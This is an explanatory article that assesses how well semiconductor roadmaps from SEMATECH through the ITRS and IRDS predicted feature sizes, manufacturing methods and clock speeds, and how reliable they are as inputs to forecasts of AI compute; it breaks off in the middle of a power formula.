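# How reliable semiconductor industry roadmaps have been as inputs to compute forecasts

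## What are semiconductor roadmaps, and what do compute forecasts take from them?

A semiconductor roadmap lists the sizes, speeds and costs that chips should reach in each coming year, often as far as fifteen years ahead. Chipmakers, their suppliers and academic researchers have written roadmaps together since the late 1980s, mainly to agree on which technical problems need solving and by when. People also use these roadmaps to make compute forecasts, which estimate how much computing power the world will have, usually in operations per second, operations per dollar, or total operations available for training and running artificial intelligence (AI).

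### From SEMATECH to the IRDS

The first industry-wide roadmaps grew out of American worry about Japanese competition. By 1985 Japanese companies made 92% of the DRAM (the main working memory of computers) sold in the United States, according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, an essay by Gargini (2023), the chairman of the present roadmap. In 1987 the US government and fourteen chip companies founded SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to regain the lead. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how about 20 planners from its future member companies led workshops between June 1987 and March 1988 on lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), packaging, testing and many other subjects. SEMATECH based its first five-year plan on the results.

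The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, widened the exercise in 1992. Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, chaired a three-day workshop in Texas. He is the source of "Moore's Law", which holds that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace, in most versions every 18 months to two years. At the workshop, about 200 people in 11 working groups set out what the industry would need for each of five chip generations, out to 2007. The result was the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). New editions followed in 1994 and 1997.

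In 1994, the roadmap's organisers assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts challenged this, but nobody could get agreement on a rule for slowing down, so the assumption stayed. The working groups then worked out what it would take to stay on that trend.

In 1998 the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) contains projections to 2016 and drew on 839 volunteer experts, a little over half of them from chipmakers. A central committee first drew up overall tables. The working groups then tied many of their own rows to a "driver" row in those tables, such as gate length. If the committee moved a driver forward by a year,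 the dependent rows moved with it by default, so dozens of rows giving the same year do not represent dozens of independent opinions.

The ITRS ended in 2015. By then phone makers and other system designers set the pace of the industry, and *Roadmapping of Nanoelectronics for the New Electronics Industry* (Gargini, Balestra and Hayashi, 2021) says that a roadmap that started from manufacturing technology and worked outwards "has shown its limits". The successor to the ITRS, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), began in May 2016 under the engineering society IEEE (IEEE, *What is the IRDS?*).

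The IRDS is still active. Its chapter teams met in Granada on 18 May 2026 for their annual revision, according to the agenda in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2026). As of August 2026, the newest edition listed in IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* was a 2025 Update. The last full edition is from 2024, though parts of it came out in 2025. Forecasters who take numbers from an update may be using figures from an earlier edition. The 2023 lithography update, for example, kept the basic tables from 2022 (IEEE, 2023).

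The IRDS is no longer the only roadmap, however. In *New Roadmap for Microelectronics*, Refai-Ahmed, Zhirnov and colleagues (2024) argue that the end of the ITRS "left a void" and years of disjointed efforts, and they present a 2023 US roadmap, the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap, as the remedy. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which launched the NTRS, now cites MAPT too, in its *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025). The consensus behind a roadmap also covers less of the industry than it did in 2001. The IRDS committee that Gargini lists for 2023 has members from Europe, Japan and the United States but none from Taiwan or Korea, home to two of the most advanced manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung.

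### Half-pitch, gate length and node

The two most important lengths in these documents are the half-pitch and the gate length. The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring parallel lines on a chip, and it determines how tightly circuits can be packed. The gate length is the length of a transistor's control electrode, measured along the path of the current, and it mainly determines how fast the transistor switches. The 2001 ITRS paired a DRAM half-pitch of 130 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) with a microprocessor gate length half as long, at 65 nm.

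A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the ITRS named after the DRAM half-pitch. Each full node shrinks lengths to about 0.7 of their former value. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, the same circuit then fits in half the area. The time this takes is the node cycle. These are two rows of the 2001 edition, at three-year intervals:

| Year of production | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
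|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch (nm) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Microprocessor physical gate length (nm) | 65 | 37 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |

The half-pitch row takes five steps in fifteen years, so density doubles five times and ends up 32 times higher. The industry had been moving faster, at one node every two years between 1995 and 2001. At that pace, density would double seven and a half times in fifteen years, for a gain of about 180 times. A cycle of T years shrinks lengths by 1 − 0.5^(1/(2T)) a year, which is 10.9% for three years and 15.9% for two. Compounded over the full horizon (the gap between the date of a projection and the date it is about), that difference changes the projected density gain almost sixfold. The 2001 edition treated the three-year cycle as uncertain and planned to reconsider a two-year cycle in 2002.

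Node names no longer correspond to any physical dimension. Gargini complains that companies now sell "5 nm" and "3 nm" technologies, although the most advanced chips of 2023 belonged to a node of about 12 nm under the 1994 half-pitch definition. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) collects IRDS values for gate length, which is 14 nm at the "2 nm" node of 2025 and 12 nm at the "5 Å" (0.5 nm) node of 2037. The node name shrinks by a factor of four over that period, while gate length falls by only a seventh. Squaring the ratio of two node names therefore does not give a valid estimate of the density gain.

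### How to read a roadmap table

The 2001 ITRS has a "near-term" column for every year from 2001 to 2007, but "long-term" columns only for 2010, 2013 and 2016. A long-term entry can therefore be off by a year or so simply because the best estimate fell between columns.

The colour of a cell shows how much anyone knew about reaching its value:

- White means that manufacturable solutions exist and engineers are optimising them.
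- Yellow means that manufacturable solutions are known.
- Red means that no manufacturable solution was known, at least none in which the experts had reasonable confidence.

The experts expected the industry to reach some red values eventually, perhaps late. They expected it never to reach others, because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would stop. The colour doesn't show which applies, and a forecaster who copies only the number into a spreadsheet loses the colour too. The contributors placed most red areas within the next five years and thought the "Red Brick Wall", where known solutions run out, could arrive as early as 2003. They also noticed that some readers took any number, whatever its colour, as "on the road to sure implementation", and called that "a serious mistake".

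The roadmap counts a technology as in production once one company ships 10,000 parts a month, made with production tooling, and a second company follows within three months. In the roadmap's own example, a factory that starts 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month, with 430 chips of 140 square millimetres on each and a 70% yield, makes about 6 million chips a month. At the same chip size and yield, 10,000 parts need only about 33 wafers. A single factory can take another 9 to 12 months to reach full output, and most of the world's capacity at any time runs on older technology. A compute forecast that treats the year of production as the year in which the technology becomes common will therefore be too early, even if the roadmap is exactly right.

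### Target, requirement or prediction?

Semiconductor roadmaps contain predictions, targets and requirements, often in one table, but compute forecasts need predictions. A prediction is a claim about what will happen. A target is a value that people intend to reach, and they can miss it without anyone having made a false claim. A requirement is the minimum performance a component needs if chips are to hit some target.

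The 2001 ITRS is openly both a forecast and a set of targets. It promises in its foreword to predict the main trends, and its tables give "current best estimates" of timing. But according to its introduction, the contributors wrote it "in the spirit of a challenge", starting from what the industry must develop to stay on Moore's Law. Companies treated the values as goals to reach ahead of schedule, so publishing the roadmap could itself change the outcome.

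The clearest case is cost, where the table records what the market would need, not an engineering forecast. It puts the "affordable" cost of a transistor in a high-performance microprocessor at 97 microcents in 2001 and 0.54 in 2016, a fall of about 180 times. The committee got these figures by extending past selling prices and subtracting a profit margin, independently of its projections for chip size and density. Density in the same edition rises only about 32 times, so the remaining factor of five or six had to come from elsewhere. The glossary lists candidates such as larger wafers, cheaper equipment and better design. Someone forecasting operations per dollar could easily mistake the cost figures for engineering projections.

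The ambiguity remains in the IRDS, which IEEE describes as "a set of predictions", while the summary of its main chapter on logic and memory, in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) 2024 Edition* (2024), refers to the "requirements" for sustaining progress. This does little harm to device researchers. *Towards ultra-scaled nanoelectronics using the zipper material system Bi2O2Se/Bi2SeO5* (2025) tests a new transistor material and compares its projected current with the IRDS value for 2035, 790 microamperes per micrometre of width. It calls that value a "target" in one sentence and a "requirement" in the next. Either word works there because the comparison only needs a benchmark, but the value doesn't show whether factories will be making such transistors in 2035.

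### Consensus roadmaps, vendor roadmaps and capacity projections

The NTRS, ITRS and IRDS are consensus roadmaps. Experts from many organisations agree on them, they look about fifteen years ahead, and they bind no single firm. A vendor roadmap is one company's announced plan for its manufacturing processes or products. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, presents one every spring. *TSMC Tech Symposium 2025* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025) compares that year's roadmap with the previous one, and *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* (Design & Reuse) describes a more recent plan. TSMC's roadmaps cover a much shorter period than the consensus ones, but TSMC controls its own factories and has customers waiting.

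Capacity projections estimate how many wafers, finished packages or memory stacks the world's factories will produce. They come from manufacturers, market analysts and sometimes the forecasters themselves. Some documents don't fit neatly into any of these categories. For example, the Belgian research institute imec publishes its own long-range roadmap, which reflects neither an industry consensus nor a manufacturer's plans. The latest version puts a "0.3nm" node in 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*).

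### From roadmap numbers to total compute

A forecast of total compute, however elaborate, comes down to a product:

total compute = chips made × performance per chip × share in use

"Chips made" has to count every chip still in service, so it adds up several years of output. Performance per chip splits further:

performance per chip = transistors × clock rate × operations per transistor per cycle

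The 2001 ITRS glossary gives a shorter formula for microprocessors, clock frequency times instructions per clock. Splitting instructions per clock separates the transistors that manufacturing supplies from what designers do with them.

Suppose an accelerator, a chip built for the highly parallel arithmetic of AI, has 100 billion transistors, runs at 2 billion cycles per second and performs 10^15 operations per second. Dividing its performance by its transistor count and clock rate gives 0.000005 operations per transistor per cycle, or one operation per cycle for every 200,000 transistors. Ten million such chips, with half in use at any moment, would supply 5 × 10^21 operations per second.

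Each factor draws on a different kind of source:

| Factor | Where forecasters can get it |
|---|---|
| Chips made | Capacity projections for wafers, packaging and memory |
| Transistors per chip | Consensus roadmaps for density; vendor roadmaps for the next few years and for chip size |
| Clock rate | Consensus roadmaps in the past; now mostly vendors' product plans |
| Operations per transistor per cycle | Vendors' product plans, or past trends in chip design |
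| Share in use | Nothing in the chip industry's roadmaps |

Consensus roadmaps therefore bear most directly on one factor, the number of transistors. Projecting even that requires an assumption about chip area, because transistors per chip equal density times area. The 2001 edition held microprocessor area constant through 2016. Accelerator makers can instead join several large chips in one package, which raises the transistor count without a new process node. Larger chips also reduce the first factor, since fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

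Accelerators differ most from ordinary processors in operations per transistor per cycle. According to Gargini, after heat limited clock rates in the early 2000s, performance growth returned to near its old rate only when designers gave up some of the general-purpose processor's flexibility and fitted hardware to particular tasks. A table of half-pitches doesn't show that gain. It also doesn't help estimate the share in use, which depends on how quickly data centres are built and powered, how long owners keep old chips running and how busy they keep them.

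## Did feature sizes and new manufacturing methods arrive when projected?

Half-pitch shrank faster than the roadmaps of the 1990s projected, and it stayed within about three years of the 2001 edition's schedule through 2016. Processor gate length was seven years behind schedule by then. New manufacturing methods have the poorest record. Of six that the 2001 edition gave dates for, one arrived on time, three came between two and nine years late, and two never reached volume production.

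### The three-year cycle of the 1990s

The 1992 roadmap projected 0.10 µm (100 nm) features for 2007. The 1994 edition kept that date and added 0.07 µm for 2010, according to the tables that Spencer and Seidel reprint. Chipmakers reached 0.10 µm around 2003.

| Feature size | 1992 edition | 1994 edition | 1999 edition | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 µm | 1995 | 1995 | – | 1995 |
| 0.25 µm | 1998 | 1998 | – | 1997 |
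| 0.18 µm | 2001 | 2001 | – | 1999 |
| 0.13 µm | 2004 (0.12 µm) | 2004 | 2002 | 2001 |
| 0.10 µm | 2007 | 2007 | 2005 | about 2003 |
| 0.07 µm | – | 2010 | 2008 | 2006–07 |

Both early editions assumed a new node every three years, but from 1995 to 2001 one arrived every two years. At that pace, each node arrives early by a third of the projected wait, so the error grows with the horizon. In 1995, the roadmap placed 0.10 µm twelve years away, and it arrived after eight. The same wrong assumption explains both this four-year error and the one-year error at 0.25 µm.

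For a compute forecast, the error in density matters more than the error in the date. Over six years, a projected three-year cycle gives two doublings of density (4×), while an actual two-year cycle gives three (8×). After t years, the projection is too low by a factor of 2^(t/6), which doubles every six years. The 1994 edition projected 0.18 µm features for 2001, but the industry had reached 0.13 µm, which implies about 1.9 times (0.18²/0.13²) the projected density.

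The roadmap committee saw the acceleration early but was slow to build it into its projections. According to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), the central tables of the ITRS's 2000 update, contributors noticed in 1998 and 1999 that nodes were arriving at least a year ahead of the 1997 roadmap, and they discussed moving 130 nm forward to 2001. The 1999 edition still applied a three-year cycle and left 130 nm in 2002. In 2000 the committee moved it to 2001 and drew up three scenarios for later nodes. The most cautious put 100 nm in 2005 and the most aggressive put 90 nm in 2004, but all three returned to a three-year cycle after that.

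The contributors had technical reasons for caution. The 1999 edition had placed the "Red Brick Wall" at 100 nm in 2005, and the 2001 ITRS moved the date up to 2003. Chipmakers passed 100 nm at about that time without stopping. The 2001 edition's projection of another three-year cycle turned out to be a good forecast, though it looked stubborn after so many feature sizes had arrived early.

### The 2001 edition against the chips of 2016

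The 2001 edition projected that in 2016 DRAM and processors would both have a half-pitch of 22 nm, and that processors would have a gate length of 9 nm. Samsung began mass-producing its 18 nm-class DRAM in early 2016. Intel was then making its processors on a process it calls 14 nm, which had been in production since 2014. According to Intel's published figures, the tightest metal lines in that process have a pitch of 52 nm, or a half-pitch of 26 nm, and the gates are about 20 nm long.

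| Quantity | Projected for 2016 | 2016 product | When the 2001 schedule reaches the product's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch | 22 nm | 18 nm | late 2017 |
| Processor half-pitch | 22 nm | 26 nm | mid-2014 |
| Processor gate length | 9 nm | about 20 nm | 2009 |

The last column interpolates between the roadmap's columns, or extends its three-year cycle where needed. Samsung started making 20 nm DRAM in 2014, almost three years ahead of schedule, and 18 nm DRAM a little under two years early. But Samsung was the only producer both times, and the roadmap counts a technology as in production only once a second company makes it. Micron and SK Hynix followed with comparable 18 nm-class DRAM in 2017, so by a rule close to the roadmap's, that size arrived almost exactly on schedule.

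Processors were slightly late. Intel's 26 nm half-pitch was about a year and a half behind the 2016 value, and TSMC's 10 nm process brought the half-pitch down to about 22 nm in 2017. But a forecaster could defend any delay from one year to four, depending on which wires are measured. The first metal layer of Intel's process has a wider pitch of 70 nm, which gives a half-pitch of 35 nm, and that was due in 2012.

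DRAM half-pitch fell from 130 nm in 2001 to 18 nm in 2016, which is 5.7 shrinks by a factor of 0.7, or one every 2.6 years. The committee's projection of one every three years was closer to this than the recent pace of one every two years. Extending the two-year trend from 2001 would have given 9.7 nm for 2016 and overstated density by a factor of 3.4, while the roadmap understated it by a factor of 1.5. For this quantity over this period, the expert consensus was more accurate than extrapolating the latest trend, although it had been less accurate in the 1990s.

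### Why gate length stopped

The 2001 roadmap projected that gates would shrink from 65 nm to 25 nm by 2007, and then by a factor of 0.7 every three years. According to WikiChip, a semiconductor encyclopaedia, Intel's gates reached 25 nm with its 45 nm process, which entered production in 2007. That would match the roadmap exactly, but other published figures for the same process run as high as 35 nm, so the match may partly depend on which measurement is used. Either way, gates effectively stopped shrinking at that point. WikiChip reports that they got longer after the 32 nm process, while other parts of the transistor kept shrinking.

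Leakage limited how short transistor channels could be made. A gate turns a transistor off by controlling the electric field in the channel beneath it. When the channel is very short, the voltage at its far end (the drain) pulls current across even when the gate is off. For this reason, *More Moore* (2020), the IRDS chapter on logic and memory, projects that channel length will stop shrinking at about 12 nm. The roadmap therefore no longer includes the 9 nm length that its predecessor had scheduled for 2016.

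Gates that short exist in laboratories. At a 2023 conference, Intel showed prototype transistors with channels made from a sheet of material a few atoms thick, a type of material that could allow gate lengths below 10 nm (I-Connect007, *Intel Demonstrates Breakthroughs in Next-Generation Transistor Scaling for Future Nodes*). A year later, Intel presented a 6 nm gate length as a possible further step, but Victor Moroz of the design-software company Synopsys said at the same meeting that channel shrinking was near its end (3D InCites, *3D integration themes become a reality at IEDM 2024*, 2025).

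The roadmap was slow to reflect the stall. Tables from the late 2000s still projected a gate length of 5.6 nm and a metal half-pitch of 14 nm for 2020. The half-pitch projection was fairly close, since the IRDS classed the most advanced chips of 2020 as an 18 nm node. The projected gate length was far too short, since the IRDS value for 2025 is still 14 nm.

The stall in gate length did far more damage to projections of speed than to projections of transistor counts. The gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, has to fit the gate itself, a metal contact and an insulating spacer on each side of the gate. Designers could therefore keep the gate at about 20 nm and still reduce the pitch by shrinking the contact and spacers.

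### How node names parted from dimensions

To check a roadmap's accuracy, a forecaster has to know what its node labels measure, and sources don't fully agree even about the past. WikiChip says the ITRS traditionally used the smallest half-pitch of the first metal layer. The 2001 edition used the DRAM half-pitch. SemiWiki, a trade site, says the node once equalled the gate length. These measurements were once so close that the difference mattered little. In the late 1990s, processor makers began shrinking gates faster than wires, so one number could no longer describe both.

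Node labels were already somewhat loose in 2001. The 2001 ITRS noted that some companies sold "half nodes", such as 150 nm, between the full ones. It also let some regions keep an older series of labels (100, 70, 50, 35 and 25 nm), whose dates ran a year ahead of the new series. It therefore makes little sense to score that edition's projections with a precision finer than a year.

The larger break came when chipmakers kept multiplying the node name by about 0.7 each generation while dimensions shrank by less. The IRDS's 2020 edition stated that the "5 nm" generation was really an 18 nm node under the old definition (EDACafe, 2020). Extending the 2001 schedule past 2016 at the same three-year pace puts 5 nm around 2029 and 18 nm in late 2017. Chips with the "5 nm" name arrived in 2020, so the industry was about nine years ahead of the roadmap by name but more than two years behind it by dimension.

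Names also mislead about the size of each step. If the names were lengths, Intel's change from "Intel 7" to "Intel 4" would triple density, because (7/4)² is 3.1. According to AnandTech's *Intel 4 Process Node In Detail*, gate pitch went from 60 to 50 nm and the tightest metal pitch from 40 to 30 nm, so the product of the two fell by a factor of 1.6. Intel claims that density doubled, because it also cut the height of its standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers assemble logic, to 0.59 of what it was.

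The gap should widen further. In slides that give the real dimensions behind the names, Samavedam, in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, lists imec's plans:

| Name | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nm | 42–45 | 20–22 |
| A14 (1.4 nm) | 40–44 | 17–19 |
| A10 (1 nm) | 38–42 | 15–17 |
| A7 (0.7 nm) and beyond | 36–40 | 13–15 |

The number in the node name shrinks by a factor of 2.9 from "2nm" to "A7", which would mean eight times the density if dimensions shrank in proportion. At the midpoints of the ranges, the product of the two pitches falls by a factor of only 1.7. Other lists use the same names for slightly different dimensions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms* lists a pitch of 18 nm for the "10A" (1 nm) node.

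Pitches avoid this problem because renaming a product does not change them. SemiWiki recommends gate pitch times metal pitch as a measure of process density, and describes work by ASML, which makes lithography machines, that relates half of each pitch to the node. The measure misses gains from cell height, as the Intel example shows.

Even new process names are now appearing more slowly. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publisher, dates "5 nm" to 2020 and "3 nm" to 2022, but says chipmakers' customers have stretched the time between new processes from two years to two and a half to three years. It expects "1 nm" in 2031.

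### How IRDS projections moved between editions

Most IRDS half-pitch projections are for future years, so the main way to test them is to compare editions. By that test, they haven't held up well. Tables from around 2020 projected an 8 nm half-pitch in 2028, but later tables projected it in 2033, with 7 nm in 2034. The date for 8 nm moved back by about as many years as had passed between the editions.

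An older roadmap revision extended the period of scaling but reduced how far gate pitch was expected to shrink. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports that an early IRDS white paper projected shrinking gate pitch, metal pitch and cell height until 2024, with gate pitch stopping at 24 nm. The 2020 edition moved the end of pitch scaling to about 2028 but projected a final gate pitch of 38 nm. Judged by the end date alone, the revision would look optimistic, even though its final gate pitch was 14 nm larger.

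The 24 nm figure seems to have been doubtful from the start. The white paper assumed a channel of about 12 nm and a contact of about 11 nm, which leaves only 1 nm of the 24 nm for both spacers. The 2020 figures, a 12 nm channel and a 14 nm contact in a 38 nm pitch, leave 12 nm for the spacers. The white paper's numbers could work for an upright transistor, with its contacts above and below the gate, but no chipmaker builds logic that way yet.

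Progress in density is probably slipping by less than these delays suggest. The later roadmap attributes the slower pitch scaling partly to design changes and advanced packaging (joining several chips in one package), which make shrinking the pitch less urgent. Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, for instance, shrinks a cell without shrinking any of the lines in it. The IRDS chapter *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) likewise projects that chip area per device will fall faster than line widths. A compute forecast that takes density from IRDS half-pitches alone will therefore be too low. Forecasters who add the design gains must estimate them separately, and those gains are harder to extrapolate than a pitch.

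### New methods: dates projected and dates met

Half-pitch kept to the 2001 schedule even though several of the manufacturing methods expected to achieve it did not arrive. The ITRS warned that its lists of potential solutions were illustrations and not endorsements, but it gave dates for a number of them.

| Method | Date in the 2001 edition | First volume production | What chipmakers used instead or meanwhile |
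|---|---|---|---|
| 157 nm lithography | about 2003–06 | never | 193 nm light with water under the lens |
| High-κ gate insulator | about 2005 | 2007 | thin oxynitride, strained silicon |
| Metal gate | about 2007 | 2007 | – |
| FinFET-type transistor | about 2007 | 2012 | flat transistors with strain and high-κ |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 45 nm node, 2010 | 2019 | repeated exposures with 193 nm light |
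| 450 mm wafers | 2013 | never | more 300 mm factories |

### Lithography

The smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of its light and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ depends on the process but can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. One way to print smaller features is to use a shorter wavelength. In 2001 the most advanced light source was 193 nm, and the next planned was 157 nm. The 2001 edition listed 157 nm lithography among the advances that factories would have to adopt over the next two to five years, although poor resists (the light-sensitive coatings) and a shortage of calcium fluoride for the lenses had already slowed its development.

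Intel dropped 157 nm lithography from its plans in 2003, and the rest of the industry soon did the same. They had found that they could achieve the same end more cheaply by keeping 193 nm light and filling the gap between lens and wafer with water. The water raises the possible numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, which lowers the theoretical minimum half-pitch with 193 nm light from 52 nm to 36 nm. The limit for a 157 nm machine without water was 42 nm. Staying at 193 nm also let chipmakers keep most of their existing materials.

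Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The 2001 edition predicted that conventional light would fall short from the 45 nm node, due in 2010, and named EUV and electron projection as the candidates to replace it. Electron projection never reached production. Samsung and TSMC began using EUV to produce logic chips in 2019, nine years late. By then the industry had passed 45, 32 and 22 nm with 193 nm light and multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra exposure adds expense and time, but multiple patterning worked soon enough to keep half-pitch close to schedule.

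EUV has since become routine. The IRDS reported in 2023 that advanced logic depends on it and that DRAM makers had started volume production with it. It also concluded that EUV will not replace multiple patterning and that chipmakers will probably have to double-pattern with EUV as well. Samavedam puts the smallest pitch that current machines can print in a single exposure at 28 to 32 nm, and the metal pitch at the "2nm" node is already 20 to 22 nm.

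The next generation of EUV machines raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. The IRDS projected their introduction for 2024, and Intel installed the first one around then. The projected date referred to early use by chipmakers, and the chapter listed better light sources, masks and resists as still necessary for production.

Even before 2001, the industry had extended an old method for longer than planned. At the SEMATECH workshops of 1987–88, the lithography group listed X-rays as an option for 0.35 µm. Spencer and Seidel recount that nobody there planned to extend the existing I-line machines, which used ultraviolet light from mercury lamps, to 0.35 µm. The industry decided to do so in 1994.

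### Transistors

The insulating layer under the gate leaks current when it is thinner than about 2 nm. A high-κ material, which has a higher dielectric constant, leaks less because a thicker layer of it gives the gate the same electrical control. The 2001 edition said that chips might need such materials by around 2005, and that low-power chips for portable devices would probably need them first. Intel introduced them in late 2007, about two years later than projected, in high-performance processors. Most makers of low-power chips followed about three years after that, the reverse of the expected order. The same Intel process introduced the metal gate electrode, which the edition expected by about 2007. It is the only method in the table that arrived on time.

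Strained silicon, in which a stretched or squeezed crystal lets current flow more easily, made high-κ less urgent. The 2001 edition listed strained silicon among the issues for the years after 2007, but Intel was shipping it by early 2004. Of the methods the edition discussed, it is the clearest case of an early arrival.

A FinFET has a channel that stands up like a fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides of it for better control. Two chapters of the 2001 edition suggested that FinFETs might enter manufacturing around 2007, while the chapter on factories put the move away from flat transistors at the 45 nm node, around 2010. Intel's 22 nm process brought FinFETs to market in 2012, five years after the first date and two years after the second.

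EDACafe says the ITRS has a "proven track record" because it predicted strained silicon, high-κ with metal gates and FinFETs as early as 1998. The roadmap did identify the right changes, from about six years ahead for strained silicon to fourteen for FinFETs, which is what researchers and equipment makers need from it. But a compute forecast depends on the dates, and those were off by zero to five years in one direction and more than three in the other.

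The IRDS projected the next change more accurately, though over a shorter horizon. Its 2020 edition projected that FinFETs would last until 2025 and that a move to gate-all-around transistors, whose gate surrounds the channel on every side, would start after 2022. Samsung began producing them in mid-2022 and TSMC in late 2025. But Samsung had already announced its plans by 2020, so the contributors were partly repeating what a manufacturer had made public.

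### Wafer size

The 1994 edition set 300 mm as the standard wafer size for the 0.18 and 0.13 µm generations, which it dated to 2001 and 2004. Factories started to ramp up 300 mm production in 2001, but the date was right only because two errors cancelled out. The 0.18 µm generation had arrived two years early, on the older 200 mm wafers, and 300 mm wafers came a generation late.

The next step, to 450 mm wafers, did not happen. The 2001 ITRS projected that factories starting more than 20,000 wafers a month would move from 300 to 450 mm in 2013. That date, twelve years after the 300 mm conversion, looks more like a judgement about a comfortable interval than a forecast of engineering progress. The same edition includes doubts about whether manufacturers could grow silicon crystals that wide at a reasonable cost.

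Intel, TSMC, Samsung and other chipmakers set up a joint programme in 2011 to develop 450 mm wafer manufacturing, but equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine for a handful of customers. ASML suspended its work on 450 mm machines in 2013, and the programme wound down a few years later. The industry built more and larger 300 mm factories instead. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, so a forecaster who had the right number of wafers but used the roadmap's wafer size would have overstated silicon supply by up to that factor in every year since 2013.

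## Why were the projections of clock speed so wrong?

The 2001 ITRS projected that processors would run at 28.8 GHz (28.8 billion cycles per second) in 2016. The desktop processors Intel sold that year peaked at 4.2 GHz. This was the roadmap's worst failure. The contributors understood the physical problem that would stop clock rates from rising, and the same edition included an estimate of its size, but the model they used to project clock rates left it out.

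### Projected and actual clock rates

At first the projections were too low. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) put the clock rate at 1.7 GHz in 2001, but Intel's processors already ran at 2.0 GHz, according to the Intel lecture *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005). Intel's chips passed 3 GHz in late 2002, when the roadmap's figure was 2.3 GHz. By 2005 the projections were too high, and the error kept growing.

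| Year | 2001 projection (GHz) | Intel desktop processor (GHz) | Projected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The last three actual figures are Intel's published peak speeds for the Core 2 Extreme, the Core i7-980X and the Core i7-6700K. The projection would still be far too high if compared with faster processors. IBM's mainframe chips ran at about 5 GHz in 2016, and the roadmap projected almost six times that speed.

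The projection implies growth of 21% a year from 2001 to 2016. Peak clock speed actually grew 5% a year over that period, and less than 1% a year from 2005 to 2016. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz, a speed the 2001 edition projected for 2007.

Extrapolating the recent trend would have given a far worse projection. Young's figures show Intel's clock rates rising from 100 MHz in 1991 to 2 GHz in 2001, or 35% a year. Another 15 years at that rate gives about 180 GHz. The contributors expected a slowdown, but for the wrong reason, and they greatly underestimated it.

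Some readers overlooked that these were projections. The source note for *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, lists "data" for 1976–1999 from an economic study and "data" for 2001–2016 from the ITRS's 2002 update.

### How the contributors calculated clock rates

A processor works through each instruction in stages, like a production line, and every stage has to finish within one clock cycle. The length of a cycle therefore depends on how many logic gates a signal passes through in one stage and how long each gate takes. Engineers measure this in fanout-of-four (FO4) delays. One FO4 delay is the time an inverter, the simplest logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. The model is then:

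clock rate = 1 / (FO4 delays per cycle × duration of one FO4 delay)

Clock rates had doubled with each generation of technology. The ITRS's *System Drivers* chapter (2001), which contains the model, attributes a factor of about 1.4 to faster transistors and another 1.4 to shorter pipeline stages. A cycle took 32 FO4 delays at the 180 nm node and 26 at 130 nm.

The contributors did not think stages could keep getting shorter, and they gave three reasons:

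- A clock signal loses its shape if the cycle is shorter than 6 to 8 FO4 delays.
- The circuits that hold data between stages use up 2 to 3 FO4 delays each time, so as stages get shorter, more of the cycle goes to overhead.
- Basic steps such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading from the nearest memory set a practical minimum of about 14 to 16 FO4 delays.

They therefore fixed the clock cycle at 16 FO4 delays from the 90 nm node onwards, so clock rates would then rise only as fast as transistor speed, at about 17% a year.

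The published numbers fit this description closely. At 1.68 GHz, a cycle lasts 594 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), or 26 delays of about 23 picoseconds. At 28.8 GHz, it lasts 35 picoseconds, or 16 delays of 2.2 picoseconds. Shorter stages contribute a factor of only 1.6 to the 17-fold rise in clock rate. Faster transistors have to supply the remaining factor of 10.5, or 17% a year for 15 years.

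The projection depended almost entirely on that 17%, which was not an independent forecast. The System Drivers chapter says that past clock trends "have been interpreted" as requirements for future transistor speed. In other words, the group responsible for transistors set its targets to continue the historical rise in clock rates, and the model then used those targets to project clock rates. Neither step included a check on whether a chip could run that fast without overheating, so the process could not produce a much lower number.

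The limit of 16 FO4 delays hardly mattered. Intel shortened its pipeline stages aggressively until 2004, when it released a version of the Pentium 4 with 31 of them. The Core 2 processors that replaced it in 2006 had 14 stages and lower clock rates. Designers had gone back to doing more work per cycle because very fast clocks used too much power.

### Dennard scaling and the power formula

Each time a logic gate switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. The power this takes across a whole chip is:

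P = αCV²f

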